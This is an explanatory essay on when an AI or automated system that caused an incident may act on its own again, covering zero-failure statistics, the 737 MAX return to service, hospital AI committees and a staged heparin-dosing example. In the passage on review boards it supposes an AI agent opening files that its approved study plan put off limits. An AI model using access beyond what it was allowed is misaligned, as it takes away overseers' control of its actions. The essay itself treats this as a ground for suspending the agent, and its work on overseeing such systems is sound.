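*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons this formula for complications they had not yet seen, and credited it to Hanley. It works well for more than about 30 cases. The more common approximate methods can't handle a count of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that medical studies with no adverse events often don't report an upper bound.

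If one error occurs, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one error is 5%. That comes to about 4.7/n, and for two errors it is about 6.3/n:

| Independent cases | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

A run of 250 cases without an error supports only the claim that the system's error rate is below about 1.2%. To support the claim that the rate is below 0.01% (1 in 10,000), the system needs about 30,000 cases without an error, or about 47,000 if it makes one error.

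The authority has to fix the number of cases in advance. If a company could restart the count after every error, a system that is wrong 1% of the time would need only about 1,130 cases on average to get 250 right in a row.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future cases, and that reviewers recognise every error. Ten renewals for the same patient, for example, are not independent. If reviewers catch only half of all errors, 250 cases with no detected errors support a bound of 2.4%, not 1.2%.

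Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that the rule ignores what people already know. They would start with an estimate based on existing knowledge and update it with the new cases. They also warn that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions. For example, suppose doctors make a particular error in 2% of cases, and a new system has made none in 50. The upper bound on the system's error rate is about 6%. A hospital that compared these figures would reject the system even if there were good reasons to expect a rate far below the doctors'.

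This is a fair objection to treating the bound as the best estimate. After an incident, however, existing knowledge includes the system's failure, and a starting estimate that accounts for this failure may well be less favourable than before.

### Severity as well as rate

The 3/n bound is the same for every kind of error that hasn't occurred. After 250 clean cases, a hospital can say that the software makes fatal errors less than 1.2% of the time and spelling mistakes less than 1.2% of the time. A rate of 1% might be acceptable for spelling mistakes but would be unacceptable for fatal errors.

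A single limit on the overall error rate can also favour the more dangerous system. A system that delays ten refills in every 1,000 by a day is much safer than one that doubles the dose of a blood thinner in one of every 1,000, even though it makes ten times as many errors. An authority should therefore set a separate limit for each level of severity.

For the most severe errors, no realistic number of supervised cases will be enough to justify restoring autonomy. The authority then has to rely more on tests that recreate the danger, a narrow authorised scope, and limits outside the AI, such as a pump that blocks doses above a set maximum.

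### How many miles would prove a car safe

The classic statement of this problem is *Driving to Safety* (2016), which Kalra and Paddock wrote for the US research institute RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, based on the 2013 death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a case, the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

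That is the easiest of three questions they asked:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

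The 11 billion miles in the last row would give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive that far. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone, and called for other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in.

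Engineers on a system-safety mailing list replied to RAND's analysis within days. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags will still protect people in driverless cars, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. He read RAND's graph as showing that about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016) added that this holds only if the cars drive in the same range of conditions as people, and in the same proportions.

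Bishop's shortcut also assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no worse than a person's. The Cruise case casts doubt on that assumption, because the car made a crash worse by dragging the pedestrian afterwards. A count of crashes would have recorded one event with or without the dragging.

Fleets have also grown far beyond the 100 cars RAND assumed. Waymo recalled almost 3,900 in June 2026. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about four months. Waymo's actual 61.5 million miles in California are plenty for judging injuries but too few for judging deaths. Only a company that already has permission can drive this much, so mileage is scarce for a suspended fleet.

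Another reply was that waiting can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars and found no conditions under which holding out for much safer cars reduced deaths in the long term. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. This is a good argument against demanding 275 million clean miles from a suspended company. It doesn't justify returning a car to the road with a known, unrepaired fault, because the benefit in the model comes from introducing improving vehicles years earlier, while repairing one fleet might take months.

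### Whether old evidence survives an update

A repair is an update, so evidence from before the repair is about a different version of the system. A company may want to count, for example, the system's 10,000 good decisions from before an incident but exclude the incident because it has fixed the cause. This is reasonable only if the company can show that the repair changed the faulty behaviour and nothing else.

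After changing conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that old results still hold by isolating the part they changed. Retraining an AI model, however, can change its answer to any question, including ones it used to get right. A practical check is to run old cases through both versions of the model. If the answers match in 9,990 of 10,000 cases, the old results for those cases still hold, and clinicians can examine the ten that differ. This check does not test kinds of cases missing from the old records, and it cannot show how a patient would have responded to a different dose.

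Chen and colleagues offer a way to track such doubts. Their framework builds on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. It adds "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, each of which the developer must answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. Under this scheme, an update would count as a defeater against every claim whose evidence came from the previous version. This makes it harder to reuse old evidence without saying so, but someone still has to judge whether each answer is good enough.

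The authority should treat updates differently depending on what they change. An update to the dosing model, or to how it processes laboratory results, should trigger a replay and a period of supervision, but a new screen colour needs no fresh evidence about dosing.

### Whether supervised behaviour predicts unsupervised behaviour

To learn how supervised software would behave alone, someone has to record what it proposed and work out what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Kalra and Paddock describe engineers doing this for test cars by analysing whether a car would have crashed if the driver had not taken over.

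That analysis gets harder the further it goes past the moment when the person took over. Cruise's fault appeared only after a collision, when the car tried to pull over. A safety driver would very probably have kept the car still, so even years of supervised driving might not have revealed the fault. Similarly, when a doctor corrects a dangerous dose, no one sees how the software would have treated the overdosed patient.

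People may also supply better information while supervising. A nurse who has to approve each dose may check the patient's weight before entering it. Once the software acts alone, she may enter the weight in a hurry, and the software will make more mistakes even though it hasn't changed.

Supervised results are most useful when each decision is short and separate, as with a prescription renewal, and when reviewers decide before seeing the software's answer. They are much less useful for a long series of actions in which one mistake leads to another. Simulation can help there, because it shows the consequences of an error without harming anyone. Some uncertainty will remain until the system works unsupervised, which is a reason to start on a small scale.

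### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fullest precedent for returning an automatic system to service is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its control function MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was conventional software, not AI, but it moved part of the aircraft's tail without the pilots' approval.

Most details of the repair and return come from FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of its review. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, this made the pilot's controls feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it did so again five seconds after each time the pilots corrected it with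 their switches.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

For those four months, safety depended mainly on pilots recognising the fault and overriding it. Flight data from both crashes showed that the crews could not effectively manage the tail's movement along with everything else the faulty sensor set off in the cockpit. The FAA later required that safety not depend on how quickly a crew responds to any foreseeable failure of this part of the aircraft.

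The repaired MCAS compares two sensors and doesn't act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always counter that push with the control column. The FAA identified seven safety issues in all, including poor calibration of a replacement sensor and a warning message that worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

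One of the seven came from a review that went beyond the crashes and found a very unlikely computer fault that would also have required a fast response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects the fault and shuts off the faulty commands. Boeing also found wiring that didn't meet the separation rules. Fixing only the cause of the two crashes would have left both problems in place.

The FAA normally has manufacturers do some of its checking, but it did all the checking of the MCAS changes itself. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, which included about 50 hours of the FAA's own flight and simulator tests and an analysis of over 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists trials of crew workload with pilots from four airlines in December 2019, two software audits and a certification flight test. Pilots from several countries, with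 varied experience of the aircraft, then tried out the new training.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. According to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), each of the 72 US-registered aircraft needed new software, rewiring, a sensor test and a readiness flight before returning to service. Pilots needed special training, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme. FAA staff also inspected, in person, every new MAX that Boeing had built during the grounding. Most of the worldwide fleet of 390 was registered elsewhere, and each country made its own decision.

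After the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA tracked all its flights by satellite from 29 January 2021. The system flagged deviations from set limits and alerted the agency's safety division (Shepardson 2021, Reuters). These deviations included rapid descents, according to Air Freight News. The FAA obtained the data under an agreement that initially ran for one year, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Taps Aireon To Monitor 737 MAX Fleet*. Boeing staff also monitored the aircraft in flight around the clock, according to the company's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Return to Service*.

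The FAA took much longer to trust Boeing again than to trust the aircraft. In 2019 the agency stopped letting the company issue the certificates that declare each new MAX safe to fly. In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight, an accident unrelated to MCAS. The FAA capped production and later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

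The FAA then let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Both sets of inspectors reported similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Based on that evidence, the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Over the same period, it raised the production limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47. Boeing took about seven years to regain its authority to certify aircraft, compared with 20 months for the MAX design to regain approval.

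The alternating weeks were an unusually good test of an operator because the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own on the same production lines. The test was still imperfect, since Boeing knew it was being tested and may have taken extra care.

The 737 MAX precedent applies only partly to AI. MCAS followed a few explicit rules, so engineers could trace each movement of the tail to a sensor reading and a rule. They often can't trace a learned model's actions this way. Also, few hospitals or state agencies could spend anything close to 60,000 hours on a review.

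### Who should decide

The body that imposed a restriction should also decide when to lift it. The restricted company knows its system best, but it loses money every day it waits, so it should supply the evidence and answer questions about it but not vote on the decision.

An authority that approved the system may itself be biased, since finding the design unsafe would reflect badly on that approval. The FAA dealt with this by appointing a board of experts who had taken no part in the original certification. Some came from NASA and the US Air Force. The FAA addressed all the board's recommendations on the return to service before it lifted the grounding order. A small agency or a hospital could borrow one or two outside experts for the same purpose.

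People who work with the system should take part in the tests, as airline pilots did. They know how busy a real cockpit or ward is, and they will have to cope if the repair fails.

When countries or states decide separately, one authority can catch mistakes that another missed. Their decisions are less independent than they look if they all rely on the same evidence. The aviation authorities, for example, all reviewed identical data from Boeing. An authority makes it easier for others to disagree if it publishes its reasons and the results it relied on.

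### Returning in steps, with automatic reversal

Restoring autonomy in steps limits the damage from a wrong decision. Suppose a repaired system still makes a dangerous error once in every 200 decisions. If it acts alone on 3,000 decisions in its first month, it will make about 15 such errors. If it acts alone on only 200, it will probably make no more than two, and reviewers will still have a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

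Alternating weeks could also work for AI. A hospital could let the software act alone one week and require approval for its decisions the next, with independent clinicians grading the decisions from both. The hospital could then see whether the software did worse when unsupervised, which it couldn't learn from supervised operation alone.

Specified events should also return the system to supervision automatically, without a meeting. The operator then has to justify each step back towards autonomy.

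Even a good system makes minor errors, so a rule that automatically withdrew autonomy after every error would do so constantly and exhaust the reviewers. A single dangerous error or action outside the authorised scope should be enough to withdraw autonomy, while minor errors should count only when they exceed a set number. The system also needs a safe fallback. A clinician can serve as one by approving prescriptions, but the Boeing 737 MAX crews had too little time to do so. A system that acts within seconds should return to a simpler automatic mode or stop.

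Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for vehicle rules in general, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews, and requirements that change with the results. In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) proposes that federal vehicle regulation adapt to crashes, using the industry's data tracking and simulation tools. Both proposals concern rules for a whole industry, but the case for adapting requirements is stronger for a single system that has already failed, because the authority has a specific reason to doubt that system.

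### An illustration: a hospital dosing system

The hospital, the software and the numbers in this example are invented, and the thresholds are not clinical advice.

A hospital uses software to adjust drips of heparin, a blood thinner, after each blood test. It makes 3,000 adjustments a month for 250 patients. One night the laboratory resends an old result. The software treats it as new and raises the dose again, and the patient bleeds and needs a transfusion. The hospital immediately requires a clinician to approve every adjustment.

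Engineers discover that the software used the time when a result arrived, not the time when a nurse drew the blood. The vendor supplies a new version. The hospital sets these conditions before the software may act alone:

- **Cause.** An engineer from outside the company reproduces the error in the old version and confirms that the new one doesn't make it.
- **Tests.** The new version handles 500 variations of the incident without a dangerous dose. They include late, duplicate, corrected and mislabelled results, and the vendor doesn't see them in advance.
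- **Supervised record.** Clinicians choose each dose before they see the software's proposal. In 3,000 adjustments, the software proposes no dangerous dose. The reviewers also catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors.
- **Vendor.** In an unannounced drill, the vendor hands over complete logs within four hours.
- **Outside limit.** The pump itself refuses any increase of more than 20% in six hours unless a clinician confirms it.

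The software then moves through three stages:

| Stage | What it may do alone | Review | When it can move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every adjustment, before action | After meeting all the conditions above |
| 2 | Changes of up to 10%, for patients who haven't had recent surgery | Every adjustment, within an hour | After 3,000 adjustments made alone with no dangerous error |
| 3 | Changes of up to 20%, for all patients | A random 10%, plus all high-risk patients | No further stage; larger changes always need approval |

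At the end of Stage 1, the clean record supports a rate of dangerous errors below 0.1%, but only if the 3,000 adjustments are independent. Each patient's 12 adjustments involve the same illness and records. If the risk depends mainly on the patient, the effective sample size is 250, and as many as 1.2% of patients might still receive a dangerous dose. Even a rate of 0.1% would allow three dangerous errors a month. This is why Stage 2 permits only small changes and the pump keeps its own limit. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, clinicians would have to approve every adjustment for at least ten months.

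One dangerous error, or one action outside the authorised scope, returns the software to Stage 1 as soon as a reviewer records it. Minor errors return it to Stage 1 if reviewers find 14 or more in a month. About half of all adjustments, or 1,500 a month, qualify for Stage 2, and the hospital tolerates minor errors in 0.5% of them, which is seven or eight. At that rate, the count would reach 14 by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate tripled, the count would reach 14 within a month about 98% of the time.

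When the vendor updates the dosing software, the hospital first replays the previous month's cases through both versions, and clinicians examine every difference. The new version then stays in Stage 1 for at least 500 adjustments. The hospital's AI governance committee decides on each move to a later stage, with advice from an outside pharmacist. The software can be returned to an earlier stage without a vote. If the vendor fails the drill, the software stays in Stage 1 even if all its proposed doses have been correct.

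## What hospital committees can do, and what they have done

In the heparin example, one committee decides every step of the software's return, but real hospitals split such decisions among several bodies. Little is publicly known about how these bodies have responded to AI systems that acted on their own, and the best-documented case involves software that only gave advice.

### Which body can decide what

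| Body | What it may usually decide | Where its power usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance committee | Whether a tool enters use in care, within what limits, and when to withdraw it | Research studies, and the same tool at other hospitals |
| Clinical ethics committee | What advice to give about a patient's care or a hospital policy | Staff can decline the advice |
| Institutional review board | Whether a study involving people may start or continue | Ordinary care outside a study |
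| Patient-safety team | How to investigate an incident, and which changes to recommend | Managers or another committee must approve the changes |

Of a hospital's committees, the institutional review board has the clearest legal power to halt an activity. Under US federal research rules, it can suspend a study that breaks the board's requirements or is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. The second ground covers an AI that injures a participant, even before anyone knows the cause. An AI agent that hurt nobody but opened files that the approved study plan had put off limits could fall under the first ground.

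AI governance committees have no such common rule, so their powers vary. HealthLeaders describes one health system's advisory committee, whose members recommend whether a tool should go ahead, go back for more work or be declined. At UCI Health in California, vendors first answer a long questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias, and data scientists check the answers before the committee considers the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* Both accounts are mostly about approving tools, but a hospital also needs a written rule on who can withdraw one from use.

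*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of the committee at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The committee covers AI that affects clinical care and sets up a sub-committee for each tool. The sub-committee tests the tool on local patients before launch and keeps meeting afterwards to monitor its performance. A law professor with expertise in ethics sits on the main committee, which also maintains "a line of communication" with the hospital's bioethicists. AI used for research goes to the institutional review board instead.

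The Wisconsin committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the software and its performance is well known. Liao and colleagues' example is software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. This exception saves work, but software of that kind is among the few medical products that can give a result without a clinician. A committee with the same exception could end up applying closer oversight to tools that advise doctors than to tools that replace a doctor's reading. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI built into a larger product that isn't marketed as an algorithm.

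The line between care and research matters after an incident too. Suppose a hospital lets software act alone in alternate weeks to find out whether the software does worse unsupervised. If the hospital wants to decide what to do with its own copy of the software, this is probably quality improvement, which the AI governance committee can approve. If it designs the comparison to produce findings for hospitals in general, this is probably research, and the institutional review board has to approve it first.

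These bodies are unlikely to be meeting when a deviation happens at two in the morning, so someone on duty needs the authority and the means to stop the software. The committee can decide later whether that person was right to stop it. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders now design the off switch before a tool launches.

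### The sepsis alerts that Michigan turned off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, widely used warning software that missed most sepsis cases in a later evaluation. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. Published accounts differ on whether it paused the alerts or decommissioned the model.

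The software was unchanged, but the patients now included people with COVID-19, which causes fever without the bacterial infection that the model was mainly meant to catch. The same signs were therefore less reliable evidence of that infection.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' complaints matched the numbers. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

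| Across 24 hospitals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the share comes from cancelled operations, which left hospitals with fewer but sicker patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The rest of the rise comes from the 410 additional alerts a day.

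Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, so some of the additional ones may have been justified. They point out that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because the hospitals' procedures for responding assumed bacterial sepsis. The committee acted on a complaint about workload and a plausible cause, without proof that the model had become less accurate. That was reasonable for an advisory tool, since doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. Suspending software that adjusts a drip would be a harder decision, because somebody would have to take over its work immediately.

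The alerts apparently came back, since Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, later said "we use an alerting threshold of 6" in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. It is unclear when they returned or whether the committee required any evidence first. The Michigan case, like the Cruise case, shows much more about stopping a system than about restarting one.

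The fault at Michigan was also easier to notice because it annoyed people. At Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, an algorithm predicted which cancer patients were likely to die, so that doctors could discuss their wishes with them. During the pandemic its predictions got 7 percentage points worse, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that measured the decline, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Nurses don't complain about alerts that never appear, so it took a routine technical check to find the problem.

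A committee also has to check whether the figures it receives measure the right thing. In an example from IHI, a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital passed the usual test of how well a model ranks patients by risk. The oversight committee asked how often patients flagged as high-risk really were high-risk, and found a problem that didn't show up in the ranking score.

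### What hospitals dropped in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals have withdrawn other AI tools recently, but the published reasons are mostly commercial. *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before launch because the tool was far harder to set up than FMOL had been told. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant that guided patients. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) adds Renown's AI fall-detection cameras to the list. It also reports that hospitals were dropping tools because patients ignored them or because Epic, which sells hospital record systems, had made them redundant.

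There is no known published case from 2025 or 2026 of a hospital pausing an AI tool because of a safety incident and later restoring it on stated conditions. Some hospitals may well have done this without announcing it, since they usually have no duty to. Older accounts don't provide such a case either. By 2022 the Wisconsin committee had overseen ten launches and two retirements, but Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools that worked properly and were no longer needed. One of the retired tools predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in another doctor. It was no longer needed once the department was busy enough to have that doctor there every day.

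There is no known published ruling by a clinical ethics committee on an AI system's autonomous deviation. These committees usually advise in confidence, so there may be rulings that nobody outside the hospital has seen. The Utah board that called for a halt to AI prescription renewals was a state licensing body, not a hospital committee.

Hospital committees may also have had few deviations to judge. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, Dr Chawla, a hospital leader, said that there had always been a human between the organisation's AI and the patient. Where that is true, no deviation by the AI can reach a patient without human involvement.

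A theft at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, shows how easily an AI failure can go unnoticed. HealthDay's *At A Tennessee Hospital, Nurse Stole Fentanyl And AI Missed It* (2026) reports that for months, sometimes daily, a nurse took fentanyl left over from operations. Sentri7, the hospital's AI software for detecting missing drugs, raised no alarm, but colleagues noticed the nurse slurring his words and struggling to stay awake.

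The failure became public because the state nursing board mentioned it in an order about the nurse. Three specialists in drug theft told HealthDay that they had never seen a similar AI failure publicly documented. Hospitals don't have to report such failures to anyone. They must report stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but the report doesn't have to mention the software.

Sentri7's maker, Wolters Kluwer, said it remained confident in the product, and one specialist wondered whether the people using it had made a mistake. The public record doesn't show whether they had. If the software was at fault, hundreds of other hospitals that use this kind of product have a reason to know about it.

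### Who should be in charge, and when to stop

In June 2026, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides the risks into those from the AI, the surgeon using it and the hospital that introduced it. It recommends a governance committee that includes patients as well as clinicians and AI experts. A chief health AI officer would keep a list of approved tools, similar to a hospital's list of approved drugs, and monitor how each one performs. Other staff would check how clinicians use the tools day to day, much as hospital pharmacists check prescriptions.

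The white paper also gives hospitals a legal reason to withdraw a poorly performing system, since failing to do so could breach their duty to provide safe equipment. Hashimoto and colleagues want regular audits, after which the hospital would withdraw or retrain any system whose performance had changed harmfully. But they don't specify how bad a result has to be before the hospital acts, how quickly it must act, or what would justify switching the system back on, so a committee that adopted the white paper would have to write those rules itself.

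Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, get closer to such rules, though only for research. Their framework matches an institutional review board's scrutiny to how near the AI is to affecting people:

1. **Discovery.** The AI learns from existing data, and nobody uses its output.
2. **Validation.** People examine the output, but it doesn't influence any real decision.
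3. **Real-world use.** The output affects what happens to people.

Before the research starts, the team has to write down what the AI does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions people can and can't make with it. In one example, software outlines tumours on scans for surgeons planning operations on adults, and is not for use in emergencies, on children or after surgery. A statement like this amounts to an authorised scope that an investigator could compare with what the AI did.

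In the third stage, the board must make sure that people can override the AI without penalty, that participants know about the AI, and that there is a plan for turning it off safely. The team also needs a monitoring plan that names the person responsible and sets thresholds in advance for changing the system, suspending it or ending the study. Under the framework, each study sets its own thresholds, which is sensible because an error rate that is tolerable for a scheduling tool would be dangerous for a drug pump. But the protection therefore depends on the board rejecting weak thresholds.

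Projects can also move back to an earlier stage when someone refines or re-evaluates the system, which would be useful after a deviation. Repaired dosing software could return to the second stage and propose doses while clinicians choose the doses patients receive, as in Stage 1 of the heparin example.

Eto and colleagues report that more than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework. They refined it by presenting invented cases to review boards and collecting comments, many of them enthusiastic. They criticise an earlier project for measuring how easy reviewers found its questions instead of whether participants were better protected, but the same criticism applies to their own evidence. They do not describe any case in which a board suspended a study because the AI crossed a threshold.

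If the hospital puts the tool into ordinary care after a study ends, responsibility also passes entirely to the hospital's own governance bodies. A threshold that the review board approved could then lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. The AI governance committee can prevent this by adopting the research thresholds in writing on the day it takes over and changing them later only for a stated reason.

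### Reporting incidents, and rehearsing them

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published the voluntary guidance *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor their AI tools locally, because a tool may have had no consistent outside review where it is used. Tools that inform or drive clinical decisions should be checked more often than those that handle paperwork. Hospitals should agree with the vendor on who monitors the tools and how the vendor will announce updates.

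If an AI tool contributes to harm or a near miss, the hospital should record the incident as a patient-safety event in its existing incident system. Under the guidance, such events include unsafe recommendations, biased output and a serious drop in performance after an update. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report anonymously to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. If the tool is a regulated device, hospitals should also use the FDA's reporting routes.

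The guidance gives useful advice on finding and sharing problems but no steps for suspending or restarting a tool. It recommends an incident response plan for data breaches and other security failures. A hospital could follow the guidance closely and still have no plan for software that gives the wrong dose.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance. Digital Health Insights (2026) notes that the certification doesn't validate individual products. It therefore reflects how a hospital manages AI in general and provides very little evidence of whether a particular tool is ready to act alone again.

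ECRI opened a channel for reporting AI incidents in August 2026, as part of a confidential reporting network it has run since 1972. Hospitals and clinicians can report errors and near misses. ECRI investigates, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a hazard. Before opening the channel, it surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and can't give a national rate. Some 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output, which may be the most telling result because most respondents work in jobs that involve looking for errors.

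A report that omits the hospital's name still has to identify the product and version, so that other hospitals can tell whether they are running the same software.

Procedures that look complete on paper can fail when several organisations have to use them together. To address this, the University of York's *Autonomous incidents* project works through an imaginary failure, developed with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England. The suggested scenario is an AI that misses the diagnosis in many patients' scans. Researchers map the warning signs that might have preceded the failure and the data each organisation would need. Hospitals, developers and regulators would then simulate the whole investigation. York describes this as a later step, so it has not yet reported how well the participants coordinated or what went wrong.

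A hospital can try a smaller version without waiting for York's results. In an afternoon, staff on one ward could pretend the dosing software had failed and find out who has the authority to stop it, whether the off switch works, and who would set the doses that night.

### Treating software like a doctor under review

Hospitals can already let a doctor keep working while colleagues examine a concern. In the US, each hospital gives a doctor *privileges*, a list of treatments and procedures the doctor may carry out there. If one of these raises a concern, the hospital can order a focused review. It decides what to examine, who will examine it, and for how long or how many cases. Reviewers may read the doctor's records or watch procedures. The hospital then ends the review, extends it, or restricts the doctor's privileges.

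Several parts of this process carry over well to AI. A doctor's privileges resemble a system's authorised scope, and a hospital can withdraw one privilege without withdrawing the rest. A surgeon under review for one operation can often keep performing others, and software that made a mistake with a blood thinner could likewise keep renewing prescriptions for allergy tablets. Focused review also has a defined end, and a hospital can bring in an outside reviewer if its own staff are too close to the doctor.

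Hashimoto and colleagues use the same comparison, but to suggest that hospitals should credential surgeons to use particular AI tools. Specialty societies would help, much as hospitals now combine local checks with board certification. Certification would cover the tool's known failures and when to override it. This would make the surgeon a better supervisor, but it wouldn't test the software.

The comparison fails most seriously because a doctor works in one or two places and software can be in hundreds. Suppose dosing software makes a dangerous error once in every 20,000 decisions, and a hospital where it makes 2,000 decisions a month puts it under focused review for three months. The reviewers have a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous errors, in which case the hospital might reasonably end the review. But if 200 similar hospitals use the same software, it would make about 60 dangerous errors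 in those three months.

A US hospital that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct must report the restriction to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. Other hospitals must check the database before they grant the doctor privileges. Hospitals have no equivalent way to learn that another hospital has restricted an AI tool. Such a record would arguably be more valuable for AI tools than for doctors, because other hospitals are already using the same software.

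A shared fault doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Wong and colleagues studied 24 hospitals that used the same model. The share of patients who triggered sepsis alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the change varied much more among the smaller ones. Differences in patients, equipment and working habits can make a fault noticeable in one hospital but not in another. A hospital that hears of a deviation elsewhere should therefore test its own copy immediately. It doesn't always have to switch the copy off, but it should do so, or return to review before action, if the fault could be deadly and nobody yet knows what triggers it.

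Reviewing software is also easier in some ways than reviewing a surgeon. Testers can give it 500 versions of the same difficult case overnight, and they can keep an exact copy of the version that failed. But the vendor may replace that version halfway through the review, so the hospital should either have the vendor freeze updates or restart the count after each update that affects the software's decisions.

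A committee can fairly stop software sooner, and on weaker evidence, than it could stop a doctor, as long as patients have another safe way to get the same care. Doctors have hearings and appeals because a suspended doctor may lose income and reputation. Software has no career and no right to a hearing. Its vendor has a financial interest, but a contract can deal with that.

### What to tell patients

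Patients may need to know that AI is involved in their care, that the hospital is monitoring a particular system because it deviated in the past, and that a deviation has affected them.

Existing guidance deals mainly with the general use of AI, and it is vague. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to get consent "where and when relevant", so a hospital could satisfy that guidance with a sentence on its website.

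Asking for separate consent for every tool would be excessive. Patients don't sign a form for each monitor or laboratory machine, and a long list of algorithms would probably teach them little. But telling patients that AI is used in their care has a practical benefit as well as showing respect. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, points out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, and that they can hardly report a problem with AI if they don't know it is being used. For example, a woman who knows that software sets her insulin dose can mention it when she feels faint.

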